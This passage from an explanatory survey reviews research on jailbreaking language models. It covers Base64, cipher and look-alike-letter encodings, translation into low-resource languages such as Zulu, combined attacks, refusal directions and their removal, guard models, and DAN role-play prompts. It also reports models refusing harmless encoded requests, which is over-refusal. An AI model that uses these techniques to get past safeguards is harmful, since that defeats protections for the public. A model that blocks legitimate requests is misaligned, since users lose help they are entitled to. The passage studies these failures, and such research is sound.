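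GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the three models, seemed the safest mostly because it could not read Base64. It refused only 6% of the fully encoded requests, while 91% of its replies were "Unclear". It also failed a harmless encoded question whose answer was "unicorn". GPT-4 could read Base64, so attackers could use the encoding against it. Wei and colleagues expected this to happen again with other encodings. GPT-4's replies to ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, were unclear 62% of the time, but they suggested that a later model might follow it reliably.

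Some attacks worked less well on the more capable model. The most successful role-play attack from a public jailbreak site worked on 97% of the prompts with GPT-3.5 Turbo but 75% with GPT-4, and another fell from 66% to zero. GPT-4 had also had more safety training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of capability, but it does show that a stronger model can have weaknesses that a weaker one lacks.

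The same pattern appears in newer models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined transcripts from three Claude models and found that Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not.

### A later GPT-4 and a success rate of 0.19%

A few months after the first tests, Base64 seemed to have stopped working. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, tried it on the June 2023 version of GPT-4 with 520 harmful instructions from the public AdvBench collection. It succeeded once (0.19%), compared with 0.96% for the same instructions in plain English. The researchers suggested that OpenAI might have added protection against it.

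That is plausible, but Yong and colleagues used a newer model, different prompts and a different way of labelling answers. They counted a reply that the model did not understand the language as a refusal, whereas Wei and colleagues labelled replies that showed no understanding "Unclear". Under the newer labels, a model that had become worse at reading Base64, or more inclined to say that it could not read it, would have scored as well as one that had learned to recognise harmful requests in it.

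Between the two studies, the success rate also fell for other attacks, from 75% to 56% for the best role-play prompt, from 25% to 12% for forbidding the usual wording of refusals, and from 22% to 2.5% for the agreeable opening. If the new prompts had merely been harder for every attack, Base64 would probably not have fallen so much further than the rest. The comparison is good evidence that an encoding's success rate goes out of date quickly, but weak evidence about why, and it cannot show that the newer model understood what it was refusing.

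### Refusing without recognising harm

Testing whether a model recognises harm in an encoded request also requires sending it harmless requests in the same encoding. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, read eleven papers on attacks that transform the input and two benchmarks for over-refusal, and found that this comparison was almost always missing. Wei and colleagues included one harmless question, but they used it to test the model's ability.

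Zhang and colleagues sent four small open models 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. They then replaced the letters with look-alikes from other alphabets, which the models could still read, and placed the text in the kind of template that such attacks use. The table shows how often each model refused.

| Model | Plain, harmful | Plain, harmless | Encoded, harmful | Encoded, harmless |
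|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

A benchmark that sent only harmful requests would find these four models almost equally safe under the encoding. Zhang and colleagues instead calculated

harm gap = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless ones.

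Llama's gap fell from 82 percentage points to zero, while Qwen still had a gap of 61 points. Llama had stopped distinguishing between the two kinds of request, but it had not become less cautious.

The attack template itself caused some of Llama's losses. When Zhang and colleagues put ordinary, unencoded text inside it, Llama refused 83% of the harmless requests. The template had no such effect on Qwen, whose losses came from the altered characters.

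A second alphabet, Unicode's mathematical bold letters, had a different effect. Llama refused only 59% of the harmful requests and Tülu only 44%. Tülu refused just 6% of the harmless ones, so it had become less likely to refuse harmful requests without becoming more likely to refuse harmless ones, as mismatched generalization predicts. Mistral could not read the alphabet and refused everything. None of the four models could read Base64. An encoding can therefore make a model refuse too few requests or too many, depending on the model and the encoding, and an attacker benefits only when the model refuses too few.

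The developers of Tülu 3 published the model at each stage of its training, so Zhang and colleagues could follow the gap over time. From the first stage of tuning to the last, it rose from 55 to 80 points on plain text and from 20 to 46 on the look-alike letters. Further training therefore improved the model about as much on the encoding as on plain text, but the gap on the encoding remained about 35 points smaller. Refusals of harmful encoded requests fell from 99% to 94%, so the improvement would not show up in a benchmark that counted only those refusals. These results come from small models and mostly from one encoding, and they measure refusals, not how useful the other answers were.

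### What corrupted photographs do to a classifier

Image researchers had a close relative of this problem, though not under the heading of adversarial examples. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a test called ImageNet-C from a standard collection of photographs. They applied 15 kinds of damage, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, at five levels of severity. No attacker chooses the damage. For a classifier f, a picture x with label y, and a corruption c, the test estimates

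corruption robustness = average over c of the probability that f(c(x)) = y.

Adversarial robustness measures the worst result over all allowed changes, rather than the average. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions in their test, because it is intended to measure how well a network handles corruptions that were not in its training data.

Each network's score on a corruption was its total error over five severities, divided by AlexNet's total. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, the newer network ResNet-50 scored 76.7%, about a quarter below AlexNet's 100%. On undamaged photographs, ResNet-50's error was 23.9%, which was 45% lower than AlexNet's 43.5%. Networks had improved more on pictures that resembled their training data than on damaged ones.

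Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training an image classifier on one kind of blur did not prepare it for other kinds, and training on particular corruptions did not generalise to others. These results gave researchers reason to doubt that refusals learned in English prose would carry over to every other form of text.

Adding snow to a photograph and encoding a request in Base64 both change the form of the input without changing the correct response. A snowy photograph of a cat still shows a cat, and an encoded harmful request is still harmful. An image classifier only has to recognise the object, and snow makes it less accurate by obscuring that object. A chatbot must both understand the request and decide whether to answer it, and an encoding can disable the second ability while leaving the first intact. GPT-4 answered the harmless encoded question correctly and also helped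 with 11 harmful ones. A test of accuracy alone would not detect this kind of failure.

In 2024, Souly and colleagues observed that jailbreaks, especially those with unusual encodings, often made a model's answers worse. To separate the model's ability to answer from its willingness to do so, they applied 37 jailbreaks to 313 harmful requests and sent them to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. They also applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless exam questions and gave those to GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals in safety-trained models tended to lower answer quality the most.

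Zhu and colleagues, at Anthropic, found that this loss of accuracy shrinks as models improve. They tried 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, on multiple-choice tests of scientific knowledge and reasoning, and kept the best result from ten ways of asking each question. Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Opus 4.6, set to reason for as long as possible, lost 7.7%. Across all models, the loss was 21.8% on the test that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that relied most on recall. In a preliminary test on a task that required a series of actions, even a version of Opus 4.6 lost an average of 40%. Encodings still reduce accuracy on hard tasks, but the reduction is now small when a strong model answers a factual question.

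### The argument for safety-capability parity

Wei and colleagues concluded from these failures that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a principle they called safety-capability parity.

1. An attacker can write in any form that the model can follow.
2. Pretraining gives a model abilities that nobody planned, and better models have more of them.
3. A safeguard cannot recognise harm in text that it cannot read.
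4. If the safeguard can read fewer forms than the model, some forms will therefore reach the model without the safeguard noticing the harm in them.

The first premise is hard to dispute for a chatbot that accepts any text, and the Base64 and cipher results support the second. Wei and colleagues also found that the models could discover such forms themselves. When they asked Claude v1.3 to disguise a request so that an AI system could still reconstruct it, Claude sometimes chose Base64 without any hint.

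Evidence for the third premise comes from guard models, separate programs that check prompts and answers for harm. *TRACE* (2026) tested guards on requests in Base64 and in the Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by a fixed number of places, and on the reasoning that models wrote in response. Two guards from the Qwen3Guard family scored an F1 of 0.00% on that reasoning. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of harmful items found, so a score of zero means that the guard correctly flagged none of them. Other guards did much better. Wei and colleagues point out that human reviewers have a similar difficulty, which matters because the reviewers' judgements help to train the model.

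The fourth step leaves out the option of rejecting anything the filter cannot read. A safeguard does not have to understand a text to block it. This policy would stop an encoded attack, but it would also refuse legitimate requests, since programmers paste Base64 into chatbots for ordinary reasons. Zhang and colleagues take no position on whether blanket refusal of their look-alike letters would be wrong. It may be reasonable for an encoding that almost nobody uses honestly, but it would block more legitimate requests as people find more honest uses for unusual formats.

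A safeguard can fail even when it is as capable as the model it protects. GPT-4's refusals came from the same network that read Base64, so in one sense the safeguard could interpret everything the model could, yet it still failed on a third of the prompts. A safeguard also has to apply that ability, so one that can read all of F meets only part of the developer's aim of making S cover all of F.

### Fixing encodings one at a time

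Developers might argue that they don't need a general solution, because each encoding eventually becomes known and they can then add examples of it to the safety training. This may explain the fall in Base64's success rate on GPT-4, and Anthropic seems to have dealt with role-play prompts the same way for Claude v1.3.

Attackers can combine techniques, which is the usual explanation for gaps in safety training. Ten known techniques can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so a developer who trains against each one separately has not covered any of these 165 combinations. The number of combinations matters only if a model that has learned to refuse each technique separately can still fail to refuse them together.

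Wei and colleagues' results bear on this, though not quite directly. Their simplest combination joined Base64 to an agreeable opening and a ban on the usual wording of refusals. A fair comparison is with an attacker who tries those three techniques separately. If their successes were independent, at least one would work on

1 − (1 − 0.22)(1 − 0.25)(1 − 0.34) = 61%

of the prompts with GPT-4. The combination worked on 56%, so it saved the attacker some effort but showed no special power. With Claude the same sum gives 48%, and the combination reached 66%, although the agreeable opening had never worked by itself. That looks more like a real interaction. Neither result tests the developer's proposal properly, because Base64 was still effective by itself on both models.

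In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (April 2026), Shida, Imai and Kansa tested the mismatched generalization hypothesis by attacking gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They used three elements of role and format, none of them an encoding, that they describe as ineffective individually. They reported a success rate of 14.3% for one element alone and 71.4% for all three, and took this as support for the hypothesis.

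The evidence is weaker than those percentages suggest. Shida and colleagues wrote 70 prompts in seven categories of harm, but the two rates count categories, one out of seven and five out of seven. With so few categories, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. One pair of elements also reached five out of seven, so adding the third did not raise the rate, and the study gives no result for two of the elements by themselves. Shida and colleagues suggest that the combination overloads the model's reasoning, but they did not test this. One of the elements was an expert role that made the request look like legitimate work, so competing objectives would explain the result at least as well.

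The developer's reply is therefore partly right. Training against known encodings evidently works for those encodings, and nobody has shown that combinations of well-defended techniques regularly succeed. The Tülu results are stronger evidence against the reply, because encoded requests trailed plain ones by about as much after all the later training as before it.

### Models that reason before they answer

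Another way to make S larger is to teach the model why it should refuse, in the hope that the reasons apply to forms it has never seen. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, found signs that ordinary refusal training does not make full use of what the model already knows. When they drew several answers to an unfamiliar attack and kept the best one, safety improved substantially as the number of answers grew, so the model could answer safely but did not do so consistently. They attributed this to the model basing refusals on surface features of the training examples, and they found that training models to reason about safety for each request made them more robust to unfamiliar attacks.

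OpenAI had already adopted a method of this kind for its o-series reasoning models. Its *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching a model the text of the company's safety rules and training it to reason about them before it answers. The research paper of the same name reports that the method made models more robust to jailbreaks, less prone to over-refusal, and better at generalising to unfamiliar inputs. The paper's example, which the training organisation BlueDot reproduces, is an encoded request for illicit information.

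Encodings suit this approach because a reasoning model tends to translate the request first. Its notes then contain the request in plain English, a form that safety training covers. GPT-4 did much the same in 2023 when it wrote out a decoded request and then refused it. Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, found that older models could not hold a conversation in cipher, but several newer ones could, some with much less caution. The paper also found that with reasoning switched on, these newer models decoded the messages into English and their safety training remained effective.

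Reasoning is only a partial remedy. Shida and colleagues' target, gpt-oss-20b, had the same kind of safety training and still gave harmful answers in five of the seven categories, although those attacks used plain language rather than encodings. *TRACE* includes unsafe reasoning that models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families wrote in response to encoded requests, so a model can decode a request and then work out a harmful answer. Reasoning also helps the attacker, since Opus 4.6 kept most of its accuracy under Zhu and colleagues' ciphers when it reasoned the longest.

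## Languages that safety training did not cover

Natural languages are a harder case of mismatched generalization than encodings. Blocking every message in Base64 would inconvenience only some programmers, but blocking every message in a language such as Zulu would shut out millions of people. The model therefore has to help with honest questions in each language and still decline the harmful ones.

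A low-resource language has little text online, so pretraining data contains little of it, and safety examples in the language are even rarer. In *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies and traced weak safeguards in such languages to several causes, including uneven pretraining and a shortage of human preference judgements collected in those languages.

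### GPT-4 in twelve languages

Yong and colleagues' 2023 experiment, in which Base64 proved nearly useless against GPT-4, mainly tested translation. They translated AdvBench's 520 harmful instructions into twelve languages with Google Translate, sent them to GPT-4 and translated its replies back into English. They added no role-play or style instructions. People then labelled each reply as a harmful, on-topic answer, a refusal or unclear.

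| Language | Resource group | Harmful, on-topic | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | Low | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Scots Gaelic | Low | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | Low | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | Low | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Bengali | Middle | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Thai | Middle | 10.4% | 86.0% | 3.7% |
| Hebrew | Middle | 7.1% | 91.9% | 1.0% |
| Ukrainian | Middle | 2.3% | 96.0% | 1.7% |
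| Hindi | High | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| Arabic | High | 3.7% | 93.9% | 2.5% |
| Mandarin | High | 2.7% | 96.0% | 1.4% |
| Italian | High | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| English | High | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |

Five of the 520 requests succeeded in English and 276 in Zulu. The figure that later papers usually quote, 79%, is higher than any in the table because it pools four languages. It describes an attacker who tries Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani, and who counts a request as a success if any of them works. If the four languages succeeded independently of one another, the pooled rate would be

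1 − (1 − 0.531)(1 − 0.431)(1 − 0.289)(1 − 0.160) = 84%.

The observed combined rate is a little lower than it would be if attacks in each language succeeded independently, because they tended to succeed on some of the same requests. Attacks in a single low-resource language succeeded 35% of the time on average.

Comparing the 79% with the 1% for English therefore means comparing four tries with one. But the four middle-resource languages together reached only 22%, and the four translated high-resource languages reached 11%, so pooling raises the headline figure but doesn't account for the difference between the groups. Pooling is also realistic, because an attacker could easily try several languages. Google's translation service covered 77 low-resource languages and charged two cents per thousand characters. Zulu alone did about as well as the study's best role-play prompt, which succeeded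 56% of the time, and better than the 47% that other researchers had reported for a gradient-based attack on an earlier version of GPT-4.

Two-thirds of the replies in Hmong and Guarani were labelled "unclear". GPT-4 sometimes repeated phrases, only translated the request into English, or took a request for a hacking "script" to mean a stage play. Its harmful answers were also less detailed than those the role-play prompt produced in English. The labels record whether GPT-4 engaged with a request, so 53% is an upper limit on how often it gave real help in Zulu.

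Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion using human translators. Their MultiJail collection contains just over 300 harmful prompts in English and nine other languages, which they sent to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They distinguished an attacker, who adds a role-play jailbreak to the translated prompt, from a user who only asks in another language. Without the jailbreak, prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to produce harmful content as prompts in high-resource languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) concludes that ordinary users who ask in their own language can get less protection than those who ask in English.

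The two studies group languages differently. Bengali counts as low-resource in MultiJail but middle-resource in Yong and colleagues' study, so their group averages are not directly comparable. This also affects later tests that reuse MultiJail.

### Recognising harm and acting on it

A model that answers a harmful request in Zulu may have failed to recognise the harm, or may have recognised it and failed to refuse. The reply looks the same either way, and Yong and colleagues could not tell which had happened because OpenAI does not let outsiders inspect GPT-4's internals. Researchers can inspect open models, and have done so with a simple tool.

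As a language model reads a prompt x, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers. Let h(x) be the list at one chosen layer after the last token of the prompt. Averaging h(x) over many harmful prompts gives μ₁, and averaging it over many harmless ones gives μ₀. The difference of means, scaled to length 1, is a direction in the model's internal activity:

v = (μ₁ − μ₀) ÷ ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖.

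The score s(x) = h(x) · v measures how far a prompt lies towards the harmful side. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lists have only two entries, and that harmful English prompts average (4, 5) and harmless ones (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v is (0.6, 0.8). The average harmful prompt scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, and the average harmless one scores 1.4. Suppose also that the model refuses whenever the score exceeds 4.

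Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, computed such directions in 14 languages and called them refusal directions. To test what the directions do, they removed them by replacing h(x) with h(x) − s(x)v, which makes the score zero. When they removed the English direction, models began to comply with harmful requests in the other languages too. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts also worked, raising compliance to around 90% or more in nearly every language. The directions for different languages were also almost parallel.

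People who expected refusals to carry over from English were partly right, because one internal mechanism produces refusals in many languages. But the same study found that Llama 3.1 8B complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba, Qwen2.5 7B with 74% and Gemma 2 9B with 57%, while none of the three complied with more than 10% in English.

Wang and colleagues argued that this happens because the models separate harmful prompts from harmless ones less clearly outside English, which weakens the signal to refuse. They measured the separation with a silhouette score, which is higher when two clusters are compact and far apart. English had the highest score in all three models, but the score is a poor guide to the languages in which models comply with harmful requests. Llama scored 0.32 for Yoruba and only 0.22 for German, although it complied with 83% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and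 3.5% of those in German. Wang and colleagues acknowledged the anomaly and suggested that the harmful Yoruba prompts form a compact cluster that lies too close to the harmless one.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) disputed that explanation in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, using the same three models. They extended the test to 23 languages and grouped them by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Languages with more than 1% of the archive counted as high-resource, and those with less than 0.1% as low-resource. On average, the three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in the middle group and 43.9% in low-resource languages. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in low-resource languages, so their errors there were mainly failures to refuse harmful requests.

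Next, Aziz and colleagues computed a single direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in all 23. To test whether the scores still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, they calculated how often a random harmful prompt outscored a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This rate exceeded 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the models seldom refused. Information about harm was therefore present inside the models even when they answered harmful requests.

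But the scores of harmful prompts had shifted downwards. In the invented example, suppose harmful Swahili prompts average 3.2 and harmless ones 0.4. The scores still separate the two groups, but neither group reaches the score of 4 at which the model refuses. Adding v to h(x) raises every score by 1, which takes the harmful prompts to 4.2 and the harmless ones to 1.4. Aziz and colleagues did this in the real models and restored much of the missing refusal, though low-resource languages needed a larger addition than English and other high-resource languages.

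The two explanations are closer than the titles suggest. A downward shift would place harmful prompts between the usual harmful and harmless clusters, where Wang and colleagues found the ones that were not refused. Aziz and colleagues also found some prompts that the scores misclassified and others that a model answered even after the addition, in proportions that varied by model. Their evidence rules out a total failure to recognise harm as the general explanation, but weak recognition could still be part of it.

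The harmless prompts in this dataset come from a general collection of instructions and differ from the harmful ones in subject as well as intent, so a direction that partly tracked subjects such as weapons or hacking would also score well. Harmless questions on those subjects would be a stricter test.

If the main fault is a misplaced threshold, repairing it should take little data, and Aziz and colleagues found that it did. They used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language to adjust a small classifier that adds the direction when a prompt looks harmful and removes it when a prompt looks harmless. The difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose to 54.5 percentage points, compared with 33.6 for the better of two earlier methods given the same examples. This supports the threshold explanation, because 64 examples are very unlikely to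 have taught a model what harm is in Khmer.

### How large the gap was by 2026

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) reran MultiJail three years after the first tests, on 13 models that the paper dates to 2025 and 2026. The models gave unsafe answers 24.5% of the time in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference that chance could explain. The table shows the gap for each model, with positive numbers where the model was less safe in low-resource languages.

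| Kind of model | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Closed | o4-mini −0.5, Claude Opus 4.5 −0.3, GPT-5.2 −0.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.0, Gemini 3 Pro +2.8 |
| Large open | Kimi K2 −1.5, Qwen 3 −1.5, Llama 4 −1.1, DeepSeek V3.2 −0.1, Mistral Large 3 +8.8 |
| Small open | Gemma 2 9B +0.7, EXAONE 3.5 7.8B +9.4, Llama 3.1 8B +17.4 |

Lee and colleagues write that all the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within one point, but their figure for Gemini 3 Pro contradicts this, so the statement holds only for OpenAI and Anthropic. A gap near zero also does not make a model safe, because more than a fifth of all answers were unsafe in both groups.

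The low-resource languages in this test are Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. None of them is among the four languages in which jailbreaks worked best on GPT-4 in 2023, and jailbreaks in Bengali had worked only a quarter as often as those in Zulu. The rerun is good evidence that the gap has closed for several leading models in widely spoken languages, but it is little evidence about Hmong or Guarani.

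Translating a jailbreak can even make it less effective. In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues compared English with Korean on requests about national security and public safety. When the prompts used jailbreak tactics such as role-play, the average harm score was about 10 points lower in Korean. When the researchers asked directly, the five closed models complied 4.5 percentage points less often in Korean than in English, and the five large open models complied 6.0 points more often. The tactics probably lost some of their effect in translation because it depended on English wording that people had refined against leading models.

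*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) found the same with two small open models, which refused role-play prompts 28 and 41 points more often in Bengali than in English. Averaging results over plain and role-play prompts can therefore hide a gap between languages that would appear if each kind of prompt were scored separately.

*Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with single requests and conversations in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. Single translated requests mostly failed, and only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time (17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili).

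Marx and Dunaiski contrast these rates with the 83.49% that Deng and colleagues measured for GPT-3.5 in Swahili. A rate that high probably comes from the 2023 test that added a role-play jailbreak, so the rate for plain translations has likely fallen less than the contrast implies. Marx and Dunaiski's sample is also small, because they kept only the 47 single requests that Google had translated unusually well. A difference of ten percentage points is therefore about five prompts.

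The conversations did much better, including in English. Depending on the model, they succeeded 53% to 84% of the time in English, 60% to 78% in Afrikaans, and 42% to 71% in Swahili. These rates are high partly because Marx and Dunaiski took the 55 conversations from a collection of only successful jailbreaks. The results mainly expose a weakness in how models handle conversations, and to a lesser extent in how they handle different languages.

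When native speakers replaced the machine translations and adapted to each reply, the average success rate on three of the models rose from 60% to 76%. Much of the improvement evidently came from having a person who could respond to the model, because the rate in English, which needed no translation, rose by 15 points, more than the 12 or 13 points in Xhosa and Zulu. Marx and Dunaiski, however, concluded that translation quality was the critical factor.

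Government testers found a modest gap between English and other languages. In January 2026, AI safety institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Union published the *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026), which covers two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. Human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, and every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of English. Resistance to jailbreaks was the weakest area, with only about half the answers acceptable in Japanese, Korean or Swahili for at least one model. Japanese text is plentiful, so a shortage of text cannot be the whole explanation for these weak results.

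The exercise did not include a leading closed model, and it used one run per language. Its most useful finding may concern automated judges, which most studies of the language gap depend on. The automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, most often because it passed an answer that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content.

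### Garbled answers that pass for safe ones

A model that is poor at a language may fail to refuse a harmful request in it and still produce nothing harmful. *SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) gave four small open models 100 harmful requests in English and in Somali translations that a native speaker had checked.

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Complied in Somali | Unclear in Somali |
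|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 7% | 12% | 81% |
| Aya 23 8B | 83% | 5% | 4% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 96% | 25% | 4% | 71% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 60% | 10% | 30% |

Llama rarely refused harmful requests in Somali, but it complied with only 12% of them. Most of its answers were incoherent, off the subject or in the wrong language. Aya complied more often in English (17%) than in Somali. In Somali, the models had lost most of their general ability along with the ability to refuse. When Dahir sent them 50 harmless Somali requests, Gemma gave a helpful answer to 32% and the other three models to 2% or less.

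These models include the three that Aziz and colleagues and Wang and colleagues examined. When models in those studies failed to refuse, especially in languages such as Yoruba and Khmer, they may therefore have sometimes produced nonsense instead of harmful help. The finding that harm remains detectable inside the models would still hold, but this makes 43.9% a poor estimate of the danger.

Poor language skills can also make a model look safer than it is. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), the open model Aya 101 produced far less harmful content in Yoruba than in English because it understood little Yoruba. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) tested a model with Punjabi requests for help with illegal activities. The attack success rate rose from 69% to 82% when the researchers made the model answer in English, which suggests that its poor Punjabi had been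 limiting the harm. The effect also appears in speech models. In *RedVox* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2 was the safest of eight systems, but 9.9% of its answers were safe only because it had misunderstood the request.

The most informative tests therefore grade language and safety separately. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) did this for ten African languages, using scenarios set in the countries where people speak them. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded each answer from 0 to 100.

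| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The safety gap is 2 points for the strongest model and 44 for the weakest. The judge comes from the same developer as the top-scoring model, which may inflate that model's score but could not explain a difference this large among the other three.

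### Why some models closed the gap

Openness is probably not the cause of the difference between open and closed models. Four of the five large open models in the MultiJail rerun had almost no gap between languages. Closed models also vary. In the Yoruba tests, GPT-4o Mini's rate of harmful answers rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba, while Gemini 2.0 Flash was slightly safer in Yoruba.

Better language skills are one likely cause. Gemma 2, which handled Somali best, also kept the most refusals in Aziz and colleagues' low-resource languages (70.3%, compared with 32.5% for Llama and 28.8% for Qwen). A model that understands a harmful request better may score it closer to the refusal threshold. But language skill alone is not enough. In 2023, GPT-4 understood Zulu well enough to give on-topic answers to half of the harmful requests, and it refused only 17%.

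Developers have probably also extended safety training to more languages, which takes little work because a translation program can convert their existing English examples. The guard models PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages, and Qwen3Guard, which covers 119, both rely substantially on machine-translated English data, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* notes. A company that serves a closed model can also run a guard model around it, while someone who downloads a small open model usually gets the model alone. Reasoning may help too, if a model restates a request in English before answering. Nobody outside the companies can say how much each of these contributed, because the companies do not publish their training data and outside testers see only the final answer.

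The narrowing weakens one version of the claim that this failure is inherent. In that version, which Wei and colleagues' account could suggest, a model's safeguards always cover less than its abilities, so each language it learns becomes another way around them. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 can read Swahili but showed no measurable weakness in it. The results are compatible with a more modest version, in which safeguards do not reliably cover a new language until developers extend them. They cannot show whether greater scale alone would have closed the gap.

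Languages may also be an unusually favourable case, because developers can list all of the roughly 7,000 in advance, whereas users can keep inventing new encodings and combining old ones. Further training left Tülu 3 about as far behind on look-alike letters as before, so training that works for Swahili may not work for ciphers.

*LSR* (2026) used prompts that a native speaker might naturally write instead of translated ones, and found that refusals fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four West African languages. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested tool use by having four closed models answer English requests after retrieving a page in another language. The models gave harmful answers 50.3% of the time when told to reply in English and 57.4% when told to reply in the language of the page. The increase was concentrated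 in languages with more available text, such as Chinese and Hindi, which reverses the 2023 pattern. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), which tested models carrying out illicit tasks over several turns, found that using a non-English language gave attackers no consistent advantage.

### Why image classifiers had no close counterpart

A standard image classifier learns to recognise a cat and to output "cat" from the same labelled pictures. It tends to do badly on styles of picture that its training set leaves out. GPT-4, by contrast, learned a good deal of Zulu in one round of training and learned to refuse, mostly in English, in another.

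The closest parallel in image research is Hendrycks and Dietterich's work on damaged photographs, which involved no users. Yong and colleagues estimate that about 1.2 billion people speak low-resource languages, and any of them could encounter the gap in safety training just by asking a question in their own language.

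## Attacks written by people without technical training

Someone who writes to a chatbot in Zulu can get past its safety training by accident. Most of the people who jailbroke ChatGPT in its first year did so on purpose, but they too used only a chat window and ordinary sentences. Image classifiers had never faced attackers like these. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Attacker Moves Second* that simple algorithms that need little computation, such as projected gradient descent, broke the defences of image classifiers far more effectively than any person could.

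In the rest of computer security, attackers use programs to help them, but people devise most new attacks. Attacks on chatbots turned out to follow a similar pattern. The gradient-based attacks that researchers adapted from image work are slow and require a lot of computation (one well-known method makes 256,000 queries to produce a 20-token suffix), and skilled people routinely outperform them by trial and error.

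### How DAN spread

The best-known early jailbreak is DAN, short for "do anything now". The user asks ChatGPT to play DAN, a character with no rules, and repeats the point in several wordings. Some versions add a game in which the character loses points for every refusal, which is another use of competing objectives.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts, of which 1,405 were jailbreaks. The prompts came from public datasets and from users' posts on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. The first DAN prompt in the collection appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later.

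Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks into 131 families by similarity of wording. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine members. On average, these small families lasted 42 days, while the larger ones lasted 208 days and were shared by 24 accounts. Users were in effect searching for jailbreaks by copying and varying the prompts that worked and dropping the rest. The original DAN family stopped spreading in October 2023, possibly because OpenAI kept patching ChatGPT against it.

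Of the 803 accounts that posted at least one jailbreak, 632 posted only one. Shen and colleagues infer that most of the writers were amateurs, which is plausible, although an expert can also post once. But 28 accounts refined jailbreaks for more than 100 days, and the most active of these produced 36 over 250 days, moving from GPT-3.5 to newer models as they came out. Members of some Discord groups asked each other not to post prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

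*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) examined 78 early jailbreak prompts from one popular website and found that 76 asked the model to pretend, for example by playing a character or taking part in an imaginary experiment.

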